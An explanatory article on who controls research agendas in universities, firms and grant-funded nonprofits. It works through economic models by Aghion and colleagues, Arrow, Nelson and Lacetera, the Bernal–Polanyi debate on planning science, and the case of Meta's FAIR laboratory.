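# Academic freedom and corporate direction in setting research agendas

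## What it means to control a research agenda

A research agenda is the set of problems that a scientist, laboratory or field works on, and the methods it uses to study them. Scientists traditionally choose the agenda in universities, while in companies it is chosen by managers, who answer to the owners. Scientists, philosophers and economists have argued since at least the 1930s about which arrangement produces more useful knowledge. The answer matters to governments because they pay for much of the research.

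*Agenda control* is the right to decide which problems researchers study and by what methods. The right is of little use without money or equipment, and its character changes if someone else can withhold the results. In practice, then, controlling an agenda involves four decisions: which problems to study, which methods to use, how to allocate resources, and whether to publish.

### Four decisions, three employers

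Suppose a chemist wants to know why a new battery electrode cracks after a few hundred charges. Where the chemist works determines who decides what happens next.

| Decision | University | Battery company | Nonprofit living on a foundation grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The chemist | Managers, who may prefer a fault in the battery now on sale | The foundation picks the field; the nonprofit picks the problem in its proposal |
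| Method | The chemist | Managers, if they care to | The chemist, within the proposal |
| Resources | The university pays the salary; outside funders decide on most of the rest | Managers | The foundation |
| Publication | The chemist | The company, which may prefer a patent or secrecy | The chemist, if the grant agreement requires open results |

The nonprofit column shows only one possible arrangement, since another foundation might give money with no conditions or want a say in every experiment. The other two columns are simplified but standard. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, define academia by the scientist's control over projects and methods, and private research by the owner's or manager's control over them. According to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the guidelines that statisticians use to measure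 research spending, universities normally share their results and businesses protect theirs.

The company's chemist will probably publish less than the university's. The gap could come from *selection*, where chemists who care little about journals take company jobs, or funders back people who already work on what the funder likes. It could also come from *steering*, where an employer or funder changes what a researcher does, so that the same chemist would have published more elsewhere. Only steering is an effect of agenda control, and simply comparing the two workplaces cannot separate it from selection.

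The table also doesn't show that the person with the right to decide is often not the person who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the recognised right to make a decision *formal authority* and the effective control over it *real authority*. A research manager can always overrule a scientist. But if the manager knows much less than the scientist about the candidate projects, and their aims are not too far apart, the manager does better to approve whatever the scientist proposes than to choose blindly. The scientist then has real authority without formal authority.

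Their model puts numbers on this. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the scientist does so with probability *e*. An informed manager imposes the project that suits the manager best. If only the scientist is informed, the scientist's favourite goes ahead, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With *E* at 20 percent and *e* at 70 percent, the scientist's choice prevails 56 percent of the time, although the manager never gave up the right to refuse. (In the remaining 24 percent neither of them knows enough, and nothing happens.)

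Closer supervision gives the scientist less reason to look for good projects, because the scientist's gain from investigating is also proportional to 1 − *E*, which falls as the manager checks more. Giving the scientist formal authority restores the incentive, but the scientist will sometimes choose a project the manager would not have picked. An overloaded manager checks less, and so makes part of this trade without meaning to.

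### Academic freedom, free speech and tenure

Academic freedom covers more than control of a research agenda, but fewer researchers have it. In its *FAQs on Academic Freedom*, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) divides it into freedom in teaching, freedom in research and publication, freedom to criticise one's own institution, and freedom to speak as a citizen. Only freedom in research and publication bears directly on the agenda. Academic freedom also applies to university faculty, not company scientists. A company may let a scientist choose what to research for years, but it can withdraw that permission.

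Academic freedom gives faculty only partial control over a research agenda. The *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, issued by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and a body representing American colleges, entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", but it does not entitle them to a laboratory. A professor can be free to study cracking electrodes and have no money to do it, which is one of several ways funders and costs limit academic choice.

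Freedom of speech differs from academic freedom because it protects cranks and experts equally, whereas academic life depends on experts telling the two apart. A chemist who writes to a newspaper that electrodes crack because of the phases of the moon is exercising free speech. If the same chemist sends the claim to a journal, referees will reject it, and a promotion committee may hold it against the author, without any breach of academic freedom. According to the AAUP, free speech is a right of the individual, while a scholar's peers decide what counts as competent work.

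Tenure protects both freedoms. A tenured post continues without renewal, and under AAUP standards a university can end it only after a hearing before an elected faculty committee, at which the administration has to show adequate cause. The 1940 statement treats tenure as a means to freedom of research, teaching and outside activity, and to enough economic security to attract able people. A lecturer on a one-year contract formally has the same academic freedom, but the university can decline to renew the contract without giving a reason. The AAUP estimates that about three-quarters of faculty teach off the tenure track.

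### Why firms underinvest in basic research

Most of the argument over who should choose problems concerns *basic research*, which the OECD defines as work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research has a specific practical aim, and experimental development turns knowledge into new or better products and processes. Basic research can still have a direction. The OECD separates "pure" basic research, done for the sake of knowledge, from "oriented" basic research, which is expected to help with some broad class of problems, such as saving energy.

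The OECD expects basic researchers to have "some freedom to set goals", but it defines basic research by the purpose of the work, not by who chose it. So a company can order its staff to do oriented basic research, and a professor can freely choose an applied problem.

The standard economic case for publicly funding basic research goes back to two economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Arrow (1962) generalized the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Arrow argued that research produces information, and that information is hard to sell.

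A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before having it, and has no reason to pay after having it. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it at little cost. Using it in a product reveals part of it, and employees take more of it to their next employer. Patents only partly solve these problems. Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be resistant to high heat. No workable patent law would let the discoverer collect the full value of that finding, because this would require charging everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, every inventor whom the result prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those inventors find.

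Economists use *appropriability* for the share of a discovery's value that its owner can capture, and *spillover* for value that goes to people who did not pay for the discovery. Appropriability is lowest for basic research because its output serves mainly as an input to other people's research, where its value is hardest to foresee and charge for.

Arrow added two further difficulties. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure it, because a company with insurance against failure would try less hard to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, which Arrow thought an imperfect solution. Information also costs almost nothing to pass on, so the ideal price for it, once it exists, is close to zero. Any price high enough to reward the discoverer keeps some users away, so helping discoverers capture more of the value of their work encourages research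 but limits the use of its results.

Looking back on his 1959 paper, Nelson (2006) described such a case in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. An oncologist at Johns Hopkins University developed an antibody that picks out stem cells, and the resulting patent also claimed other antibodies that recognise the same target. The university licensed the patent exclusively to one company. A second company was the first to develop a working process for isolating the cells, but it lost the infringement suit that followed and in effect closed down.

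### What a subsidy does not settle

Suppose a study costs $10 million and would bring society $50 million in benefits, of which the company paying for it could capture $6 million. The company would turn it down because it would lose $4 million, even though society would come out $40 million ahead. A $5 million grant would change the company's mind by turning that loss into a $1 million profit. This example justifies the grant, but it doesn't show that a university must do the study or that a scientist must choose the problem. The government could pay the company to do a study from the government's own list.

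Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance research. He left largely open how to ensure the money was used well, and was willing to consider contracts with firms, contracts with individual researchers, and institutes funded by industry, government or philanthropists. Nelson preferred universities to companies for publicly funded basic research because university researchers publish. His argument is about the fourth decision, rather than the third, which Arrow's addresses. A funder could meet Nelson's concern by giving a company money on condition that it publishes everything.

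Aghion and colleagues make the same objection. Firms can't capture all the benefits of basic research, which shows why it needs a subsidy, but it is much less clear why the subsidised work should happen in a different kind of organisation. They answer with a model in which scientists accept lower pay in return for control over their work. Nelson also came to think the older reasoning was incomplete, because it explained universities by the failure of markets in basic research and left out how scientific communities work.

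One argument in Arrow's paper bears more closely on the choice of problems. Early in a line of research, nobody has strong grounds for preferring one approach to another, so it makes sense to start many different studies and drop the weaker ones as results come in. This favours variety and open results, but does not by itself favour free choice by scientists, since a well-informed director could run the same spread of projects. People had already argued about whether any director could be that well informed.

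### Bernal and Polanyi

John Desmond Bernal, a British physicist and Marxist, thought society was wasting its science. In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded the better-known book of the same title, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, disease, slavery and war persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought other evils, such as diseases without a known cure, looked permanent only because nobody had made a serious, well-funded effort to find their causes. Bernal wanted conscious, coordinated control of social life, with science at its centre, and believed that capitalism stood in the way.

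Bernal wanted to plan what science was for, largely without giving scientists orders. Within science, he wrote, "Not orders, but advice, determine action", and people collaborate because they see that they need one another's results. This kind of planning does not require socialism. A writer in The New York Review of Books observed that Bernal had foreseen techniques by which any government could direct science, though he assumed that only a socialist one would choose to. Pielke (2014), in *In Retrospect*, saw a similarity to Bernal's ideas in a 2011 report by Tom Coburn, a conservative Republican senator who wanted the US National Science Foundation to concentrate on research that would improve lives and create jobs.

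Michael Polanyi, a professor of physical chemistry at Manchester who became a philosopher, took the other side. Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* traces the dispute to Bernal's 1939 book and to the impression that a 1935 trip to the Soviet Union had left on Polanyi. Polanyi gave the mature statement of his view in *The Republic of Science* (1962), which asks the reader to imagine a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among helpers in separate rooms would fail, because few of any one person's pieces would fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another. Each watches one part of the puzzle and a few loose pieces, and whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible.

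A supervisor who told every helper what to do would limit the group to what one person can notice. On this view, scientists are in the same position. Thousands of specialists each know which problems are ready to be solved in their own small area, and they coordinate by reading one another's published results, much as buyers and sellers coordinate through prices. Secrecy would prevent this coordination as surely as central orders would.

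In Polanyi's account, scientists' freedom is limited by their peers, who decide on appointments, referee papers and guide the distribution of grants by standards of plausibility, scientific value and originality. No one person can judge all of science, but each scientist can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements together cover the whole. Polanyi wanted money, whatever its source, to follow these judgements towards the fields that were producing distinguished work. He admitted that the system sometimes wrongly suppresses original work for a time.

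Polanyi used a story to argue against planning research for social benefit. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC radio panel and could not think of a single technical use for the theory of relativity. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If two well-informed people could not foresee the application then, Einstein could hardly have aimed at it forty years earlier. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", Polanyi concluded. The story is good evidence that nobody can plan a discovery by starting from its eventual uses, but weaker evidence against directing the later stages, because the bomb came out of a directed wartime programme. Polanyi accepted direction in such emergencies, but only as an exception.

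The other main example is a failed attempt at coordination. In 1945 the committee that distributed British university grants asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi served on the chemistry panel and found its list vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, but the universities seem to have ignored the recommendation. The panel's call for a strong school of analytical chemistry never reached Polanyi in Manchester. Polanyi took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. That conclusion is too strong, because the Society had no budget to reallocate. The episode shows that universities can disregard advice, but it is weak evidence about what a funder with money could do.

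The jigsaw analogy also leaves out most of what worried Bernal, because every helper wants the same picture and the only difficulty is finding the next piece. Specialists may well know best which problem in chemistry is ready to be solved, but that knowledge does not determine how much a hungry country should spend on chemistry compared with crop science. Polanyi and Bernal had similar views on methods, but they disagreed about who should divide resources among fields and whether to do so by scientific merit, as Polanyi wanted, or by human need, as Bernal wanted.

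Few governments propose to plan all of science, and Foss (2010), in *Why Academic Freedom?*, complains that Polanyi's argument has little force against an official who wants to intervene only slightly. Polanyi also wrote that he had "merely set aside" the vast amount of research in industrial and government laboratories, so his jigsaw analogy gives a battery company no particular reason to let its chemist choose which problem to work on.

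## A model of when scientists should choose their own projects

A battery company may still have a reason to let its chemist choose projects, because a chemist who values that freedom will work for less money. Aghion and colleagues built their model of research on this exchange of pay for freedom. They assume that people can own and sell an idea at any stage of its development, which removes Arrow's problem of capturing the value of a discovery. Even so, they find that early research can belong in universities.

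Their opening example is a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. By the tenth stage, salaries are trivial compared with the $10 billion, so the priority is to have every scientist working on the drug. At the first stage, the chance that the other nine will succeed may be only one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million. If a company scientist costs $200,000 a year and a university scientist costs $100,000, the university may be the better choice, even though some of its scientists will work on other problems.

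### Two strategies and two wages

A *research line* is a chain of *k* stages that must all succeed before an idea becomes a product worth *V*. At each stage, a scientist chooses between two strategies. The *practical strategy* moves the line to its next stage with probability *p*. The *alternative strategy* never does, but the scientist may find it more interesting or expect more prestige from it. For the chemist with the cracking electrode, the practical strategy might be to test coatings, and the alternative might be to work out why the crystal swells. In the basic version of the model, the alternative strategy has no economic value.

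Each scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability *α*. Scientists find out which strategy they prefer only after studying the idea, so an employer can't hire just the people who will like the practical work. A scientist who has to follow the strategy they like less bears a personal cost, *z*, measured in money. *R* is what the scientist could earn outside research, for example by driving a taxi.

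A university lets the scientist choose which strategy to follow. Scientists there don't do work they dislike, so a wage of *R* is enough to hire them. The scientist follows the practical strategy with probability *α*, so the stage succeeds with probability *αp*.

A firm's owner cares only about money and always orders the practical strategy, which raises the chance of success to *p*. But the scientist will dislike the order with probability 1 − *α* and asks for compensation in advance, so the firm pays a wage of *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*.

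### Working backwards from the product

At the last stage, success brings in *V*. The expected payoff, after wages, is:

- in a firm, *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*
- in a university, *αpV* − *R*

The firm does better when (1 − *α*)*pV* > (1 − *α*)*z*, which simplifies to *pV* > *z*. The factor 1 − *α* cancels because the two employers get different results only when the scientist would rather do something else. In that case, ordering the scientist to do the practical work adds *pV* in expected revenue and causes displeasure equal to *z*.

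The same rule applies at earlier stages, with *V* replaced by the value of reaching the next stage. That value is smaller the further a stage is from the product, because more stages can still fail and more wages remain to be paid. The displeasure *z* stays the same, so at early enough stages giving orders costs more than it brings in.

For example, in a line of four stages with *V* = 16, *p* = 0.5, *α* = 0.5, *z* = 2 and *R* = 0, university scientists cost nothing and a firm's scientist costs 1.

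| Stage | Value of success | Payoff in a firm | Payoff in a university | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 16 | 7 | 4 | Firm |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.75 | Firm |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | University |
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.69 | 0.156 | University |

The better payoff in each row becomes the value of success in the row below. The best arrangement is to run the first two stages in a university and the last two in a firm, which makes the line worth 0.156 at the start. A firm that ran all four stages would lose money on average, because a one-in-sixteen chance of earning 16 gives it an expected revenue of 1, while its expected wage bill is 1.875. Aghion and colleagues prove that a firm working alone would lose money on any line with enough stages.

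They also prove that research should never move from a firm to a university, even if some stages are much harder than others. If a stage belongs in a university, the expected gain from directing it is below *z*. Reaching that stage must also be worth less than *z*, so directing the stage before it isn't worthwhile either. The handover should come earlier when the product is more valuable or when scientists mind direction less. Doubling *V* to 32 in the example would move stage 2 into the firm.

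The result depends on how much more firms have to pay. A university beats a firm only if the expected gain from success is below *z*, and its work is worth funding only if *α* times that gain exceeds *R*. Both can be true only if *αz* > *R*, so the firm's wage must be more than 1/*α* times the university's. With *α* at 0.5, firms would have to pay more than double. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates by the economist Scott Stern that put the real difference at 20 to 30 percent of salary. A 25 percent premium would satisfy the condition only if scientists preferred the practical strategy more than 80 percent of the time.

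Aghion and colleagues reply that such estimates cover only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and so leave out those who would not join a firm at any salary. Firms also have to pay supervisors, whom the basic model omits. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes the size of the true gap. The basic model is therefore better at explaining why research should start in universities and then move to firms than at showing how many stages should stay in the university.

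### Early privatization

Suppose a technology transfer office, which sells the rights to a university's discoveries, accepts the first positive bid. In the four-stage example, a firm would pay up to 0.25 for the idea at stage 2, although it is worth 0.625 in the university. Aghion and colleagues call this *early privatization*, moving a research line into a firm sooner than is best for society. They use sale at any positive price as an extreme benchmark, not as a typical case.

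An office might have a good reason to sell so soon. In a 2005 working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues point out that many universities may be working on the same line of research. If the office waits, another university will probably make the next breakthrough and have the more valuable idea to sell.

The sale cuts the value of the whole example line from 0.156 to 0.0625 but doubles the chance of getting a product, from 1.6 percent to 3.1 percent. The firm's scientist always does the practical work, so more lines succeed, but the extra wages exceed the value of the extra successes. This result is awkward for critics of early patents, who usually complain that patents hold innovation back.

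Early privatization can also stop a line of research from starting. If university scientists cost 0.1, and *z* is lowered to 1.8 so that the firm's wage stays at 1, the line is still worth 0.031 under the best arrangement. But if a government agency expects the university to sell the line after the first stage, the value falls to −0.0375 and the agency has no reason to fund the work.

### Why firms hire too few scientists early on

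Aghion and colleagues first assume that all scientists following the practical strategy succeed or fail together, so each stage has only one scientist. They then let each scientist succeed independently. With *n* scientists on the practical strategy, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A firm keeps hiring until another scientist would add less expected value than the wage.

Their main numerical example has eight stages, a product worth 100, a success probability of 0.1 for each scientist, *α* = 0.5, *z* = 1 and *R* = 0. A firm therefore pays each scientist 0.5. University scientists cost nothing, so in the model the university has an unlimited number of them. Success is then certain if they like the practical strategy and impossible if they don't, so the chance of success is 0.5 at every university stage. The figures after the commas are the chances of success.

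| Stage | Best arrangement | Early privatization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | University, 0.50 | University, 0.50 |
| 2 | University, 0.50 | Firm with 2.1 scientists, 0.20 |
| 3 | University, 0.50 | Firm with 11.9 scientists, 0.71 |
| 4 | Firm with 17.5 scientists, 0.84 | Same |
| 5 | Firm with 21.5 scientists, 0.90 | Same |
| 6 | Firm with 24.5 scientists, 0.92 | Same |
| 7 | Firm with 26.9 scientists, 0.94 | Same |
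| 8 | Firm with 28.9 scientists, 0.95 | Same |
| All eight | 0.078 | 0.044 |

Early privatization now lowers the chance of getting a product by 44 percent and cuts the expected value of the line from 2.08 to 0.06. The damage comes from stage 2, where success is worth only 5.91 to the firm, too little to justify hiring a third scientist at a wage of 0.5. The firm is more likely than the university to succeed at stage 3, where it can afford about twelve scientists, but this doesn't make up for its tiny team at stage 2.

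In this example, a government could raise the chance of success by refusing to let anyone own the ideas that stages 2 and 3 start from. Abolishing ownership altogether would be far worse, because every stage would then stay in the university and the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 0.004.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that university scientists cost nothing. If they cost 0.1 each, a fifth of the firm's wage, the model's equations move stage 3 into the firm and make stage 1 not worth funding, so the eight-stage line never starts. A seven-stage line would still start in the university, but it would move to the firm after the first stage.

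### When the alternative strategy starts new lines

Treating the alternative strategy as worthless overlooks that learning why crystals swell might lead the chemist to a different kind of battery. Aghion and colleagues therefore let the alternative strategy sometimes produce a breakthrough that starts new research lines. They assume these lines begin so far from a product that a firm would lose money on them, so its owner still orders the practical strategy, however many new lines the alternative might open.

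Moving a stage into a firm now has two costs: the scientist's displeasure and the loss of the new lines. The firm is better only if

*p* × (value of reaching the next stage) > *z* + (expected value of new lines).

The last term is the chance that the alternative strategy produces a breakthrough, times the number of research lines it starts, times what each is worth.

Suppose this term is 2 in the four-stage example. The threshold then rises from 2 to 4. The last stage still belongs in the firm, because the expected gain there is 8. At stage 3 the expected gain is only 3.5, so that stage now belongs in the university, where it is worth 2.75, compared with 2.5 in the firm.

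The effect is larger in the eight-stage example. The working paper assumes that each breakthrough starts ten new lines of eight stages each. The best arrangement keeps five stages in the university and yields 2.02 finished products on average, counting those from the new lines. Early privatization yields 0.26, which is 87 percent less. Assuming fewer new lines per breakthrough would shrink the gap.

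The working paper uses this version to explain why the owner of a patent might ignore some of its best uses. Its example is Myriad, a biotechnology firm that held exclusive rights to commercial uses of two breast cancer genes. Such a firm might have one possible project two stages from a product and a more valuable one five stages away. Both could be worth doing at university wages, but the longer one could lose money at the firm's higher wages. The firm would then put all its scientists on the shorter one. The example is hypothetical, and the paper does not show that Myriad dropped any such project.

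Aghion and colleagues assume that a firm couldn't sell its unwanted ideas back to a university for anything close to their full value. A university may know less than the firm about what an idea is worth, may wait for another university to pay, or may have rules that make the purchase difficult. Without this assumption, a firm would have some reason to encourage breakthroughs it couldn't use itself.

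The branching model predicts that an idea will lead to a wider range of later work in a university than in a firm. As support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its main line of business. They admit that this is not a sharp test. The study did not compare the firms with universities, and a firm can try many methods while staying in the same business. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) offers more direct evidence from research on engineered mice.

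### Firms that hold back and universities that offer prizes

Real firms do not direct all of their research. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. To allow for this, Aghion and colleagues borrow the distinction between formal and real authority. In their model, the manager has to make an effort to learn which strategy is practical. A manager who hasn't learned this leaves the choice to the scientist.

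Becoming informed with probability *λ* costs the manager *θλ*²/2, where *θ* measures how hard the project is to understand. The benefit is (1 − *α*) times the expected gain from practical work. The manager therefore chooses *λ* = (1 − *α*) × *p* × (value of reaching the next stage) / *θ*. This probability grows as the product gets closer, so firms interfere more in later stages. They also pay more, because the wage is now *R* + *λ*(1 − *α*)*z*.

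With *θ* = 4 in the four-stage example, the manager is always informed at the last stage, which is worth 5 after the cost of supervision. One stage earlier, *λ* falls to 0.31, so the firm usually leaves the scientist alone, but it still interferes too much. The stage is worth only 1.13 in the firm, compared with 1.25 in a university, and the firm would do better if it could promise in advance to investigate with a probability of only 0.06. It can't, because once the scientist has accepted a wage, interfering more takes only effort from the manager. The scientist expects this and asks for the higher wage.

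The same reasoning explains why universities might keep their promises. A dean whose pay does not depend on profits gains nothing from learning which project would make the most money, so *λ* stays at zero.

University scientists also respond to prizes, citations and professional standing. The model treats these rewards as a bonus for following the practical strategy, and a scientist's dislike of that strategy can be either mild or strong. A small bonus is enough only for scientists whose dislike is mild.

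Suppose the dislike is 0.2 half the time and 3.8 the other half, which keeps the average at 2. A bonus of 0.2 raises the chance of practical work from 50 to 75 percent and costs 0.15 on average. This increases the value of stage 2 in the original example from 0.625 to about 0.79. A bonus large enough to persuade every scientist would cost 3.8, because the university would also have to pay it to those who liked the practical work anyway, whereas a firm gets the same result for a wage of 1. Weak incentives can therefore improve early university research, but strong ones cost more than having a firm do the work.

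This calculation favors incentives because it assumes the university can tie a bonus to the scientist's choice of strategy. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, 2010) presents a shorter version of the model in which no contract can depend on that choice.

### Can a firm promise freedom?

If a firm could make a binding promise to leave a scientist alone, it could hire at the university's wage, and universities would have no advantage in the model. Aghion and colleagues rule out such a promise. Even if the contract said nothing about methods, the owner could buy laboratory equipment that works only for the practical strategy.

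Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, agree that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. But they argue that a boss can delegate informally through a *relational contract*, an agreement that no court enforces but both sides keep because they would lose future cooperation by breaking it. A firm that expects to hire scientists for decades might honour a promise of freedom to protect its reputation. Stern's result also holds when only job offers from firms are compared, according to the 2005 working paper. If scientists accept lower pay for research freedom at some firms, they must trust those firms' promises to some extent.

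Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) shows how such a promise can last for years and then weaken. Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded it in 2013 to do open research. For *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former Meta employees. One who left FAIR in 2021 recalled that researchers could once propose a project in almost any branch of AI to their manager "and just do it".

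Meta moved FAIR into its virtual reality division in 2022, and in January 2024 put it in the same group as the team building generative AI products. Former employees told Goldman that resources then shifted to products and that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams. Meta would not comment on how it divides computing power. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that the company also added a review before FAIR could publish, which some members saw as a new limit on their freedom.

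Meta said its commitment to FAIR remained strong, and LeCun called the change "a new beginning" that let the laboratory return to long-term work. But in November 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company. Former employees are not a neutral sample, but no one disputes that the reorganisations happened.

Meta directed more of FAIR's research as generative AI came closer to being a product, which fits the model. But the model also predicts that scientists with a lot of freedom would accept lower pay. Yet William Falcon, who did part of a PhD at FAIR, told Goldman that researchers there could work like professors with far more computing power and "a lot of money". Competition for a few very able people may explain the salaries, but the model leaves it out by assuming an unlimited supply of identical scientists.

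A firm's inability to make a binding promise can matter even if wages are equal. The working paper includes a two-stage version of the model in which scientists know which of two methods suits a problem and managers don't. Managers can interfere with the conventional method once it is under way, but the other method is too unfamiliar for them to do so. Scientists prefer the method that works, but they dislike interference even more.

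In a firm, a scientist would therefore always choose the unfamiliar method, and the manager would learn nothing from the choice. The manager does better by imposing the conventional method every time. In a university, nobody interferes, and the scientist picks the right method. A firm that takes over for the second stage can see which method worked and direct its own staff accordingly.

Suppose the conventional method is right 60 percent of the time. When it is right, it succeeds with probability 0.6 if a manager interferes and 0.5 if not. The unfamiliar method succeeds with probability 0.5 when it is right, and either method succeeds with probability 0.1 when it is wrong. A firm that runs both stages completes the line of research 22 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a university followed by a firm. If the conventional method were right 90 percent of the time, the firm should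 run both stages, because there would be little left to learn.

This version doesn't depend on whether wage gaps are large enough, but it does require that managers can interfere with one method and not the other. Aghion and colleagues left this version out of the published paper.

### Preferences, patents and grants

The model also assumes that all scientists at a given stage prefer the same strategy. The argument about timing depends on some agreement among them. If preferences were independent and *α* were 0.5, a field of 1,000 university scientists would always have about 500 doing practical work, as many as a firm with 500 employees. Whichever payroll was cheaper would then be the better choice at every stage, and there would be no reason to switch from one to the other partway. Aghion and colleagues note that any positive correlation is enough to restore their result. Scientists share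 fashions and ideas about which problems are interesting, so some correlation is plausible, although the paper does not measure it.

Perfect property rights make it easy to sell ideas too early. Suppose a firm in the four-stage example could capture only half of the product's value. It would value stage 4 at 3 and stage 3 at 0.5, and it would not bid for stage 2. Weaker protection would then produce the best arrangement. If the firm could capture only a quarter, it would bid only for stage 4 and leave stage 3 in the university, where it is worth 1.75 instead of 2.5. Arrow's concern that firms do too little research can therefore be right when protection is weak, and the concern that they take over too soon can be right when it is strong.

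The model also allows only one attempt at each stage. If a university team could try again after a failure, its freedom might delay a line of research by years instead of ending it. According to the working paper, the model can't represent research that reaches the right answer slowly.

The model departs furthest from ordinary university life in assuming that funding does not depend on what a scientist plans to study. In most of the examples, university research costs nothing, which Aghion and colleagues suggest reading as research that always gets funding, whatever its expected value. Where university scientists do cost something, a benevolent agency decides how many to fund without asking what they plan to do. A chemist who has to describe a project to win a grant does not have that freedom. If the funder accepts only practical proposals, the chemist faces the same interference as in a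 firm and, by the model's logic, should ask for higher pay. The model's deans leave scientists alone because they have no reason to learn enough to interfere, but a grant panel is made up of specialists who already know the field.

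## Information, secrecy and competition in other economic models

In the multistage model of Aghion and colleagues, a scientist who expects to be told what to work on asks for more pay but works just as hard. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, such a scientist also puts less effort into looking for good projects. This loss of effort helps determine when a manager should give the scientist the right to decide, even if their preferences differ.

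### When to delegate

*E* is again the manager's chance of learning what the projects are worth, and *e* is the scientist's. The manager's favourite project is worth *B* to the company, and the scientist's favourite is worth *b* to the scientist, in interest, reputation or career prospects. The company gets a fraction *m* of *B* if the scientist's favourite goes ahead, and the scientist gets a fraction *s* of *b* if the manager's favourite does. The two people's aims are closer when *m* and *s* are closer to 1.

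Before subtracting what each spends on investigating, the expected payoffs are:

| Who has formal authority | Manager's payoff | Scientist's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*emB* | *Esb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* |
| Scientist | *emB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Esb* |

In the bottom row, an informed scientist goes ahead regardless, and the manager's suggestion matters only if the scientist has learned nothing.

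The scientist's reward for a little more effort is (1 − *E*)*b* in the top row and (1 − *sE*)*b* in the bottom row, which is larger because *s* is below 1. Scientists who have authority always get their favourite if their search succeeds, even if the manager is also informed.

Suppose *E* and *s* are both 0.5. Delegation then raises the reward for effort from 0.5*b* to 0.75*b*. If the scientist's chance of learning rises in proportion, it might go from 0.4 to 0.6. With *B* = 100 and *m* = 0.8, the manager expects 66 from keeping authority and 68 from delegating, so delegation is slightly better even though the scientist never picks the company's favourite on purpose. With *m* = 0.6, the manager expects 62 from keeping authority and 56 from delegating.

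For a given *E*, the manager should delegate if

*e*′(*m* − *E*) > (1 − *E*)*em*,

where *e*′ is the scientist's chance of learning after delegation. If *e*′ were no higher than *e*, this could never hold while *m* is below 1. Giving up control therefore pays only if the scientist searches harder as a result or accepts a lower wage. It also never pays on these grounds if *E* is at least as large as *m*. Aghion and Tirole accordingly expect managers to keep decisions about what their company knows best and to delegate more when a change is new than when it copies a rival. They describe the evidence for the second prediction as weak.

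The wage argument gives a different rule. If effort is fixed, the right to decide should go to whoever would pay more for it. The scientist loses (1 − *s*)*b* when the manager's favourite goes ahead, and the company loses (1 − *m*)*B* when the scientist's favourite goes ahead. A company should therefore let its scientist decide matters that affect the scientist a lot and the company little.

A referee noted that delegation could sometimes reduce effort. A chemist may already have a pet project that is pleasant to work on but bad for the company. With formal authority, the chemist can fall back on that project whenever a search fails, and so has less reason to search. Aghion and Tirole reply that the company can rule out such a project in advance, or keep a veto for that case alone. Both remedies work only if the company can recognise a pet project.

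Authority also affects what scientists tell their managers. A chemist who tells the manager which projects look promising makes it easier for the manager to investigate. When the manager has authority, this makes the chemist more likely to get a project worth *sb* to them and less likely to get one worth *b*. The chemist gains only if *s* is greater than *e*, so a well-informed scientist whose aims differ from the manager's is better off keeping quiet. A scientist with formal authority can speak freely, because the manager's knowledge is then only a useful backup.

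### A university as a promise not to stop

A firm can also discourage a scientist by approving a project and abandoning it later. Lacetera (2006), in *The Organization of Research Activities in Industry and Academia*, argues that a firm can avoid this problem by paying a university to do the work. Universities exist to produce scientific knowledge, so they have no reason to drop a scientifically valuable project when a more profitable one appears. The firm gives up its right to redirect the work, but the scientist is more motivated.

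In the model, Lacetera assumes that university and company scientists are equally able and equally value recognition from their peers, which they get only if the original project is completed. The only difference is that the firm, unlike the university, can switch to a more profitable alternative after the scientist has done the work.

Suppose the original project is worth 100 to the firm if it succeeds, and an alternative worth 120 has a 25 percent chance of turning up. At a university, the scientist works hard enough to succeed 80 percent of the time, so outsourcing is worth 80. A company scientist has only a 75 percent chance of being allowed to finish and cuts effort by a quarter, so the original project succeeds 60 percent of the time if it continues. Keeping the project in-house is therefore worth 30 from the alternative plus 45 from the original, or 75 in all, and the firm should outsource.

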